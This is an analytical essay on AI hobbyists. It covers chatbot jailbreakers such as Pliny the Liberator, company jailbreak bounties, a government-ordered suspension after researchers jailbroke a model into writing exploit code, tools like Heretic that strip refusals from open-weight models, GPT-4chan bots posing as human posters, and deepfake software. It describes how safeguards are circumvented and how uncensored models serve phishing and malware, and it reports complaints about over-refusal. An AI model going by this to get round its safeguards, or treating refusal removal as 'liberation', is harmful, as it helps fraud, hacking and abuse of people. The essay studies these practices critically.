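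One interviewee thought the scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" who swapped ideas in group chats. The interviewees hadn't settled on a name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find your own side's weaknesses. Others suggested alchemy, spellcasting and scrying.

Most people who jailbroke chatbots for fun did it because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Another would start with an idle question and get stuck for an hour or two in what he called a trance state. Some set themselves a goal, such as getting a chatbot to recommend cannibalism, and one man gave his friends and family challenges of this kind. When he couldn't get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and Drax, he asked for one where they talked about their feelings instead, and found it much funnier.

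Many also mentioned the credit they got for adding something good to the discussion. One person's joke conversation with ChatGPT reached about 100,000 people. Another said he wanted somebody to hire him to do this, which he called a banal answer.

Many interviewees were motivated by worry about the technology itself, which hardly came up among the virus writers. One wanted people to stop believing that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, could keep ever more powerful models under control. He thought public jailbreaks would show how quickly the controls fail against a clever opponent. That is a decent reason to publish the first few jailbreaks, but the public learns very little new from the hundredth.

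The interviewees were also older and better educated than most of Gordon's virus writers, and eight of the 28 had doctorates. Twenty-four were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk. Gordon doubted that virus writers who already had jobs would grow out of the hobby, and jailbreakers with jobs may not either.

Some people have turned jailbreaking into work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research how to make models misbehave, found that many had started after seeing ordinary users get round a chatbot's safeguards and share the conversations online. Companies' professional red teams were also collecting ideas from Twitter in 2022.

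None of this shows how many jailbreakers mean harm. Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted openly and defined the activity as free of malice, so their study excluded anyone who quietly used a jailbreak to write scam emails. They also asked one interviewee to help analyse the transcripts because he knew the subject well. He probably improved their understanding, but he may also have made their account of jailbreakers more flattering.

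### What they count as going too far

The interviewees mostly thought jailbreaking was acceptable unless it harmed other people. One said that if he got a chatbot to say something rude and only he saw it, "who cares, right?" But he thought it was bad to trick a chatbot on social media into insulting strangers, because that was trolling them through a machine.

This line is clearer for what a jailbreaker does himself than for what he passes on. The same man noticed that a visitor could take control of a website that wrote illustrated stories for children. He told the interviewers that he hadn't attacked it but had explained the attack to the person who showed him the site, and that person carried it out. The site then produced pictures of beheadings. Virus writers had made much the same distinction when they said they never forced anybody to download a virus.

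Interviewees faced little social pressure not to publish. Only one had ever received a complaint about posting jailbreaks, and only once. The critic told him that publicising them was creating "a new passion", and wished he hadn't written the post. The group was much stricter about credit. When the interviewers seemed to think the same man had invented the jailbreaks in his post, he explained at length that he had only collected and discussed other people's.

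Publishing jailbreaks immediately probably did little damage in 2022. Companies were blocking attacks from week to week, and most jailbreaks produced something silly or embarrassing. Immediate publication is riskier now that a jailbroken model might find software flaws or help with a biological weapon.

### How long a shared jailbreak lasts

*Do Anything Now* (2023) measured how jailbreaks spread by grouping 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online into 131 clusters with similar wording. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, two user accounts shared each of these small clusters, in two places over 42 days. Larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days.

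Most shared jailbreaks interested hardly anybody and soon disappeared, while a few circulated for about seven months. These figures cover only the people who published jailbreaks, not the much larger number who may have copied one without posting. They also don't measure how long each jailbreak worked, since people often keep sharing jailbreaks that have stopped working.

*Do Anything Now* describes the accounts that shared jailbreak prompts as "malicious", whereas Inie and colleagues defined the people they studied as non-malicious. The two studies covered periods close enough that the same person could have counted as malicious in one and non-malicious in the other, since posting a jailbreak doesn't reveal what the poster wants to do with it.

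### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker uses the name Pliny the Liberator. According to VentureBeat, Pliny started a group for jailbreakers on the chat service Discord in May 2023 and had got round the restrictions on models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The results included instructions for making methamphetamine and pictures of pop stars taking drugs.

Pliny and a colleague, John V, spoke with altered voices on *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. According to the show notes, a Discord community that seems to be the same one has 40,000 members, and Pliny leads BT6, a group of 28 hackers.

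Pliny's circle thinks the restrictions themselves are wrong. The podcast's hosts, in their show notes, call getting round them "liberation" and training a model to refuse a lobotomy. The group publishes its methods and expects companies to publish the data from their tests. Its position on paid work is that "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested".

The show notes also make the practical argument that restrictions punish legitimate users and achieve little, because anyone refused by a company's chatbot can soon ask an open-weight model that is nearly as capable and that nobody controls. On this view, real safety work has to happen in the physical world and in the systems around the model.

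This argument is good for information already in a library, but weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, because a delay of even a few months gives software companies time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same help. smelly_vx's defence of sharing leaked malware had a similar weakness.

The group's one stated limit is that BT6 checks the skill and integrity of anyone who wants to join. But vetting 28 members doesn't restrain the many thousands of people who can read what the group publishes. The show notes describe no jailbreak that it decided not to publish.

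Pliny is credited with predicting how attackers would use Claude, Anthropic's model, 11 months before Anthropic disclosed that they had done so. A public prediction like that warns defenders but may also give attackers the idea, much as Litchfield's demonstration did before the Slammer worm. There is no sign that these attackers had heard of Pliny. The prediction suggests that jailbreakers notice real dangers early, which is a reason for companies to keep talking to them.

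### Bounties and what hunters had to sign

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. The company wrote ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. To succeed fully, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found one.

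The top reward was $15,000. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the target was a universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. The rule probably discouraged casual players too, because someone who got three answers out of ten would have a result worth posting but wouldn't win the main prize.

Anthropic then opened an eight-level version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all the levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, or nearly 900 each. Four teams, one of which had found a universal jailbreak, shared $55,000, almost twice the $30,000 advertised.

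The public's success in a week isn't directly comparable with the invited group's failure in 3,000 hours, because the invited group faced ten questions rather than eight, and a prototype rather than the later system.

Pliny took no part in the public challenge. According to Latent Space, the complaints were about faults in the website, mistakes by the automatic judge, rule changes during the contest and Anthropic's refusal to release the data. The first three are common complaints about competitions. The demand for open data was more fundamental, because the jailbreakers had always published what they found and learned from what others published, and Anthropic was asking them to contribute to a collection they couldn't see.

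OpenAI asked for more secrecy than that when it announced a bounty in July 2025 for jailbreaks of its new model's biology and chemistry safeguards. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several jailbreaks. People could enter only by application or invitation, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company.

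OpenAI kept those terms the following April in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which gave hunters five questions to beat. That summer OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000. It may have done so because too few skilled people had applied for the old reward, or only because it was more worried about its newer models.

The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than it was for most software flaws. A published method for getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen would help the people the safeguards exist to stop, and customers can do nothing to protect themselves. Fixes for jailbreaks are also less reliable than software patches. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

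The agreements also protect companies from embarrassment. A hunter who has signed away the right to discuss even the company's emails can't put pressure on it by publishing when it is slow to act, as exploit writers on Bugtraq could. OpenAI could have kept the prompts and answers secret and still let hunters describe in general terms what they had broken and how the company responded. Pliny's group might have refused that offer too, but the offer would have answered the strongest objection of people who only wanted to be able to warn the public.

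### Who came for the money

The companies have not published who their hunters were or whether they had posted jailbreaks before. Even if all 339 people in the public challenge belonged to the Discord group, they would make up less than 1% of its 40,000 members. Their share of active members would be higher, since most people in a large chat group only read. It's still hard to see any sign of hobbyists becoming hunters for the companies in large numbers.

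The bounties more likely drew a mixed crowd, and the mix depended on their terms. A public contest with a scoreboard of levels is quite like the games people were already playing in 2022. OpenAI asks applicants for a name, an affiliation and a track record, which suits somebody who already works in security or biology but is awkward for a person who won't let a podcast use their real voice.

As with software bounties, private reports have little appeal for people who mainly want to show others the result. Hunters who sign OpenAI's agreement are also unlikely to win the $50,000.

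Anthropic seems to have accepted that some people will keep posting jailbreaks publicly. In May 2025 it invited anyone who saw a universal jailbreak for biological threats on social media or a forum to report it. This lets the company learn of a jailbreak without the hobbyist's cooperation, but only after it is public.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet. Pliny soon claimed publicly to have got round them, according to SecurityWeek, and Anthropic disputed the claim. The two may have meant different things by getting round the safeguards. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said red teaming meant getting a model to do something its creators did not want, and by that standard any forbidden answer counts. Anthropic said the jailbreaks reported so far were minor because they unblocked only requests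 that were unlikely to be dangerous.

On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details but that the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak.

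By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, not Pliny, and the government had learned of their report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

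Anthropic argued, much as jailbreakers do, that the trick gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It seems to have been right in this case, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The strongest legal pressure in the episode fell on the company and its customers, not on people who jailbreak for fun. It may even have encouraged them, because a government order brings a lot of attention to anyone trying to show that AI companies don't have their models under control.

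Afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic adds up scores for how much the technique offers an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Most of the games from 2022 would presumably have scored 0 on a scale like this.

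On the last of the four, a technique that is already public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. A hobbyist can therefore make a discovery more serious by posting it. This describes the risk fairly, but Pliny's circle judges conduct in the opposite way.

### Bans, blocks and trusted partners

AI companies' terms of use generally forbid people to bypass the safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who does. This is a mild threat to a hobbyist who can sign up again with another email address, as curl's maintainers discovered, but it matters more to somebody who uses the same account for work. A company that banned every jailbreaker would also lose touch with people whose posts had taught its testers a good deal.

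Companies now rely more on limiting what their public models will do. Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks requests for help writing exploits, testing other systems for weaknesses and hunting for bug bounties, even though security workers do all of these legitimately. Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking them until it could limit access to "known good actors". Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went only to selected organisations. In September 2026 OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-6 Astra model to reviewing and repairing code after the model developed exploits in tests, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026).

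These limits can give harmless people a reason to jailbreak. If Marta asked Fable 5 to help her write the recipe exploit on her old laptop, it would probably refuse, because it can't tell her from a criminal. She could give up, write the exploit herself, or look for a jailbreak somebody had posted. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

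A trusted-user scheme would solve the problem for a security firm, which can prove who it is and what it's working on. Marta has no employer in the field and no track record. Unless the companies find a way to vet individuals, she will have to become a professional to get the help, and Pliny would have to give up the pseudonym.

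## Hobbyists who remove refusals from open-weight models

If a company's chatbot refuses to help Marta write her recipe exploit, she can skip the search for a jailbreak and download an open-weight model that a hobbyist has altered so that it rarely refuses. She can run it on her laptop, where no company can read her questions or close her account. Hobbyists have given away thousands of these models. Hosting sites have removed a few, but removing the original does little once other people have copied it.

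### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video on 3 June 2022 about what he called the worst AI ever. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Mellor (2022). Racist and antisemitic posts are common on that board, and the model, GPT-4chan, imitated them very well.

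Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reported that they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours. The board's users always suspect that government agents are among them, so they had to rule that out first. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) reports that the users worked out after a few days that the posters were bots, and that Kilcher then adjusted the bots and put them back on the board.

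He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, along with code for running the model on a server, and set up a website where anybody could try it. He did not release the code for the posting bots. In the model card, the notes published with a model, he warned that GPT-4chan would probably produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, first said the model could stay because Kilcher had given clear warnings, but the company switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the site, according to *The worst AI ever*. Staff then rushed out a way to restrict who could download a model, known as gating, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted the company before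 he published the model, and an employee admitted that they should probably have asked him to wait until gating was ready.

On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. About 360 people had signed it by early July, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Leon Derczynski, who later helped interview the first chatbot jailbreakers. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, for example to help detect it. They objected to Kilcher posting his model's output on a real forum while passing the bots off as people.

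So the signatories were condemning Kilcher for spreading, while Hugging Face could only act on publishing. The bots stopped once 4chan blocked him and he moved on, but nobody could recall the 1,400 downloaded copies of the model. Kilcher had also reversed the virus writers' custom, since he used his model on strangers and withheld the code for the bots. Keeping that code private was a weak safeguard, because an ordinary programmer can write a posting bot, while fine-tuning a model took knowledge that few people had in 2022.

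Kilcher told his critics that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm and that older models could have done the same. He called the project a prank and said that people on that board expected bots and foul language. He was probably right that the posts did little damage there. The Gradient compared his argument to publishing a malware kit and declaring it safe a few days later because nothing had happened yet. The comparison is fair for the weights, which strangers could use anywhere, but less fair for the posts.

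He also said GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, a leading model of the time, because it scored slightly higher on a standard test. Both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The Gradient pointed out that training a model on nonsense would probably have raised its score too, by moving its answers closer to random.

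Kilcher seems to have been motivated by curiosity and a taste for provocation. He spent about three months on the project and at first meant to write a paper on whether the bots could pass for people. The video became the fifth most watched on his channel, although he earned no advertising money from it. Readers of Reddit's machine-learning forum and of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, mostly liked it, while commenters on Hugging Face and the forum LessWrong mostly didn't. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher who had said that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, received a stream of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

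### Eric Hartford's reasons

Most hobbyists want a model that does what they tell it to, and few have followed Kilcher in building one to be vile. People can cheaply train or edit the refusals out of an open-weight model. Hobbyists call the best-known editing method abliteration.

Eric Hartford published several uncensored models in 2023, and so many people asked about them that he explained his reasons in a blog post, *Uncensored Models*. His first reason was cultural. Many open models had learned to refuse from training examples that ChatGPT generated, so he thought they had also picked up American manners and a progressive political slant. He believed Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model.

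His next reason was that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. He argued that a novelist needs villains who do terrible things, and that being curious about how a bomb works is different from building one. He also defended erotic role play as legal and nobody else's business. One commenter told him this was obviously all he wanted, but Hartford had already listed "sexy stories" among the benefits.

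He then argued that because he owns his computer, the model on it should do what he wants, as his toaster, car and knife do. Finally, he wanted a model without refusals as a base to which different groups could add whatever values they liked.

Hartford thought it was good that public chatbots refused to explain how to make bombs or methamphetamine. He ended by telling readers that they were responsible for whatever they did with a model's output, just as they were with a knife, a car or a lighter.

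The ownership argument is persuasive for what somebody does at home, but Hartford also published his models. The comparison with a car doesn't justify that, because governments test drivers and register cars precisely because cars can hurt other people. And unlike a knife, a published model can be copied a million times for free.

China's rules give the argument from culture some support. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested models on 50 requests that their makers might want them to refuse. More than a quarter concerned Chinese rules, including one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people would call a refusal to write that poem censorship. But Hartford's plan depended on different groups building their own models on top of the uncensored ones, and there is little sign that many have done so.

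### Heretic

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some understanding of how a model works inside. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic, a free program that removes them automatically, sometimes within minutes. He told NPR, in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), that a handful of companies were deciding what was acceptable, which created "a stifling intellectual climate". He also worried that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, nobody would ever be able to dislodge them.

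His concern about power is harder to dismiss than Hartford's toaster comparison. Governments and large companies can get models with fewer restrictions, as the selected organisations that received Mythos 5 did, and Marta can't. But giving everyone an unrestricted model wouldn't obviously spread power evenly, because a rich organisation can run thousands of copies of the best model while Marta runs a small one on her laptop.

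10a Labs found that the number of accounts making uncensored models rose from about 640 to at least 1,055 after Heretic appeared. Nearly half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with about 70% of those who used the older training methods. One account published uncensored models from 72 different families in 79 days. Its owner is unlikely to have had a use in mind for each one, so this looks more like collecting. In 1991, Bontchev had feared that published virus code would have much the same effect.

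### Counting them

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to 12,000, mostly because people count different things.

| Source | Counted up to | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Listings whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unlocked" or "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 original models plus compressed copies, blends of several models, and training data |
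| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

The 11,598 models counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* include some whose makers never trained them to refuse anything. One of these, the original Mistral 7B, accounts for more than 19 million downloads. It is a raw model from a French company, so hobbyists had no refusal training to remove. Counting it makes sense in a study of what criminals could use, but it exaggerates what hobbyists have done.

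Sokhansanj's search terms will also have matched some role-play models that still refuse many requests. He recorded 43.1 million downloads in all, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face had over two million models at the time, and well under 1% were uncensored.

To test whether models labelled uncensored really were, he tried his 50 requests on 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80% on average and the ordinary ones with 19%. For requests such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost nothing in the ordinary models to more than three quarters in the altered ones. GPT-5 marked the answers, and its marks matched his own on nearly all of a sample of 300. The altered models were still rather reluctant to write bigoted material, perhaps because the people who alter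 them care less about that kind of request.

Most of the makers are individuals or small teams. According to 10a Labs, 61% of them have published only one model, while 22 accounts made almost a third of the total. A largely separate group makes compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on home computers. Three accounts produced 52% of these. One of them, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has held about 3,000 discussions with users. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who seems to convert whatever models come along. He has converted more than 26,000, of which only 6% are uncensored.

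Some of this work has become a business. Hartford's later models, called Dolphin, became so popular that the company Venice.ai hired him to make one for its paid service, and hobbyists then copied that model 73 times. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, September 2026) reports on a start-up that makes its money by removing refusals. Some of these hobbyists turned their hobby into a profession in about three years, compared with about a decade for the hackers of the 1990s.

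### What people do with them

Nobody can see what people ask a model on their own computer, so the best evidence comes from the programs they build around uncensored models and publish on GitHub. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Only 92 programs were for sexual role play or stories, though that must understate demand, since somebody who just wants to chat has no reason to publish a program.

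The document programs are good evidence that many users just want fewer needless refusals. A firm that feeds a model thousands of old court reports doesn't want it to refuse the ones that describe a murder. On one programmers' forum, a user suspected that teaching models to refuse risky questions had also made them worse at harmless ones.

10a Labs classed 411 of the programs, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious. These included programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware, along with any whose content specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked a sample by hand. A student's password-cracking exercise could easily have been classed with a criminal's tool. The company classed the rest as ambiguous and had no category for clearly harmless programs.

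Most of the programs have hardly any following. The 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", an average of about seven each. The exceptions include a "master hacker" chatbot with 201 stars, whose maker also offers a malware generator. Both programs run on one of Hartford's Dolphin models.

The commercial services are more troubling. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 websites running on uncensored models. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Erotic role play was among the most common uses of these models, and some of it involved children. The paper also found 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums, in which experienced users taught beginners to build their own version of the paid chatbots that criminals sell to one another. Virus groups mentored beginners in a similar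 way, but they had a custom against harming people that these forums lack.

### "A search engine would tell you the same"

Weidmann told NPR that a model processes and retrieves information much as a search engine does, so some criminals will inevitably use it. Kilcher had made a similar argument about older models. The argument is a good reply to people alarmed that a model will explain how to make methamphetamine, because that information is easy to find.

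There is some early evidence for this. *Malla* (2024), by some of the researchers who wrote *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined services that criminals had built on language models. Several ran on hobbyists' uncensored models, and at least one ran on OpenAI's Davinci-003, which the researchers also counted as uncensored. Davinci-003 was better than the hobbyists' models at writing malicious code and phishing emails, so criminals at that point lost little by avoiding the hobbyists' models.

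The argument is weaker when the user wants work done, not just information. A search engine may find an article on phishing, but it won't write 500 different emails in good Dutch. A raw model hasn't been trained to refuse, but it isn't a full substitute either, because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Hartford wanted a model that followed instructions without refusing them, and that combination makes uncensored models convenient for both novelists and fraudsters.

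Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, described an abliterated model that responded to talk of making a bomb with cheerful praise for "a great idea". He worried that, for a lonely person with a grudge, the praise could be worse than the instructions. Search engines don't offer such praise, but no study has shown that it has had this effect on anybody.

Direct evidence of harm is still mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a Trump Tower. When a user of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, another member told them about Heretic. The first claim may be false, and nobody knows whether the scammer succeeded or would have found another way. Both stories still show that people who mean harm know about these tools.

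### What the hobbyists expect of one another

The hobbyists have few rules about harm and mostly leave responsibility for it to the user. Hartford did this by comparing models to knives and lighters, and Kilcher did it in his model card. Mario had done the same in the warning in his Trojan generator.

These hobbyists are more demanding about quality. Venice.ai advertised that Hartford's model refused only 2.2% of the time. They also try to preserve the rest of the model's abilities, and Sokhansanj found that only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense. They thank people who explain their methods, and they build on each other's work. Hartford, for example, started from a script that someone else had written for another model.

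The virus writers' custom doesn't translate well. Most makers of uncensored models only publish them, so someone who uploads one and never harms anyone with it has fully kept to that custom. A stricter one would have to cover which models people shouldn't remove refusals from, as the amateur biologists' codes covered what people should make. Nothing like that seems to have caught on, and a team that takes requests from the public has little interest in turning them down.

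### Licences, takedowns and gating

Some companies forbid harmful uses in the licences of the models they release. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that at least a quarter of the open models behind the uncensored websites were being used in breach of their licences. A licence might worry a firm that is easy to find and sue, but it means little to a pseudonymous hobbyist, because the company would have to identify them and then decide that a lawsuit was worth the bad publicity.

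Hugging Face has more power because it can delete models. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, uncensored models break its content policy, but it acts only when somebody complains. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that the site had removed one model, which its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but had left thousands of others up. He thought the way the site handled its policy mattered more now that the chip maker Nvidia owned it. If removal depends on marketing, a maker can avoid it by changing the description without changing the model.

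Deleting all uncensored models would also hinder useful work. Security researchers use them to study attacks, the police may use them to simulate terrorist plots, and Marta could use one to finish her exploit and report the flaw. A model's listing rarely shows who will download it.

Takedowns also come too late. According to 10a Labs, hobbyists make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original uncensored model, and one maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies on other accounts. A third of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites. Gating has a similar weakness, since anyone who gets access can upload an ungated copy.

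10a Labs suggested that the accounts making compressed copies were the bottleneck in the system, because few of them are large. This was partly tested in 2026, when the profile and models of Triangle104, the second-largest of these accounts, vanished from Hugging Face. It had published 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs gave no reason for the disappearance and said that copies were still around. Nobody seems to have measured whether downloads fell.

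Compressed copies may also matter less than one would expect from their number. Sokhansanj estimated that compressed models were almost half of the listings but only about a tenth of the downloads. That is hard to reconcile with his finding that mradermacher, which specialises in compressed copies, had a fifth of all downloads, so I wouldn't rely much on either figure.

Convenience probably matters more than the number of models on offer. People were publishing about 30 new programs built on uncensored models each month in mid-2024, and at least 140 a month by late 2025. Most of this growth came before Heretic and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Hartford's Dolphin models were in Ollama's catalogue, and they power 30% of the programs 10a Labs found. The timing doesn't prove Ollama caused the growth, but it suggests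 that removing a model from a popular catalogue would deter casual users, even if determined users could still get it.

Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case Hugging Face and similar sites removed abliterated models. In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of such models. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that people could use them to "build weapons of mass destruction". Political pressure like this may make hosting sites more careful, but it also gives people like Weidmann a reason to spread copies before any law is passed.

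### Models that never learned

Makers of open-weight models have also tried to make their safeguards harder to remove, and this may have worked better for some models than others. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of uncensored listings to 1.4% after March 2025, and Sokhansanj thought hobbyists had found Phi's refusals harder to remove. Hobbyists may also just have preferred other models, since Alibaba's had become very good and popular.

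Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising approach. Abliteration stops a model from refusing, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Michigan Public reported early research in which filtering out text about making biological weapons reduced how often a model gave harmful answers. However, filtering can also remove biology that is useful in medicine, and a determined user could still give the model the missing documents.

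Whether removing refusals matters depends on how capable the open models are. In 2023 they were well behind the best commercial ones, which limited what anybody could do with an uncensored version. The latest International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind. In November 2026 George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said they were almost as good as the leading models and that anyone could now have them without guardrails. Kurtz has a commercial interest in the threat, but the gap has plainly narrowed.

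By May 2026 the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were becoming good at writing exploits as well as finding flaws. If open models stay less than a year behind, they should reach that level by the spring of 2027, and hobbyists will have uncensored versions soon afterwards. Most of the models hobbyists alter today are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, but the best open models are much larger, so the first people to use the uncensored versions will probably be those who can rent more powerful computers.

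Filtering the training data is unlikely to help much with exploits, because writing one draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which is what most customers want the model for. By contrast, a developer can leave out most of what a model would need to know about cultivating a dangerous biological virus.

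## Open-source deepfake tools and the pressure on their hosts

A deepfake is a synthetic picture or video of a real person that looks authentic, and most deepfakes online are sexual images of women who did not consent. A text model that never refuses does harm only when someone misuses it, but hobbyists often build image models to depict one particular person, so the likely victim is known before anyone downloads the file. Pressure on the websites that host deepfake tools has sometimes worked within days, but copies of many of the tools have kept circulating.

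### DeepNude

In June 2019 the news site Motherboard wrote about an app called DeepNude, which turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. According to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, the app cost $50. Business Insider reported that traffic from the article overloaded the app's servers, and that its makers promised to restore it in a few days. Instead they withdrew it for good, saying "the probability that people will misuse it is too high".

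The creator of DeepNude called himself Alberto. Earlier on the day he took the app offline, he told The Verge that someone else would soon make such an app if he didn't, and that his team would give it up if they saw people misusing it. Motherboard's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* describes him as a "technology enthusiast" who acted out of curiosity and a wish to learn.

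Plenty of virus writers said the same about themselves, but unlike DeepNude's creator, they didn't charge $50. It is hard to think of a use for DeepNude that wasn't misuse, so he can't have discovered the problem that week. Hostile publicity probably changed his mind, and faster than any prosecution could have.

The withdrawal notice acknowledged that copies would circulate. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reported that critics feared people would abuse the versions still available, and quoted a victims' group that wished it could disable them all. Alberto could stop selling the app, but like the creator of the Cabir worm, he could not control the copies that already existed.

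### Rules in a face-swapping project

Alberto worked with a small team and set no rules for his customers, but a larger group of volunteers who make free face-swapping software did try to set some. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 11 people involved in that project, including developers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users. All were men, most often aged 35 to 44. A project leader posted the invitation in the group's chat room, so people with something to hide had little reason to reply.

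The project grew out of code that an anonymous user had posted on a Reddit forum that Reddit later banned. The project's leaders said publicly that they opposed making fakes of people without their consent. They banned anyone who discussed sexual content in their chat room and refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornography.

Unlike the virus writers' custom, this rule also covered whom the members would teach, and it had some effect because the software was awkward to use. But a beginner could get help by not mentioning what he was making. One leader said people using the software that way are "not going to tell us".

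The leaders blamed their lack of control on the licence. They had released the code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anybody use it for any purpose, and changing the licence would need the agreement of many anonymous past contributors. Widder and colleagues pointed out that one leader who complained about this had helped choose the licence.

They had also considered a filter to block nudity and a watermark to mark the results as fake. They decided against both because anyone with the source code could remove them. Worse, users might move to a copy of the project run by people with no rules. One contributor disagreed. He thought people who wanted pornography weren't interested in how the software worked, so a filter would stop many of them even though a good programmer could remove it. He was probably right, since convenience also seems to matter a lot to people who use uncensored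 text models.

Several contributors said the technology would spread whatever they did. Others compared themselves to paint manufacturers or to the makers of Photoshop. Some argued that more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. The software was probably used in an attempt to influence an election, and a leader said that those responsible would otherwise have used another app.

That may be true of any single project, but the leaders of every project can make the same argument by pointing to the others. It also doesn't explain why the leaders banned anyone. A better explanation is that they disliked these uses and didn't want their work associated with such videos. One said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if somebody misused the software, but it would bother him if a bad video went viral with the project's name on it.

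The same concern shows in how he handled crash reports, the automatic messages describing what went wrong in the software. These sometimes revealed that a user was making pornography. He tried not to read that part because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software. Users he would have banned from the chat room therefore helped him fix bugs and benefited from the improved program.

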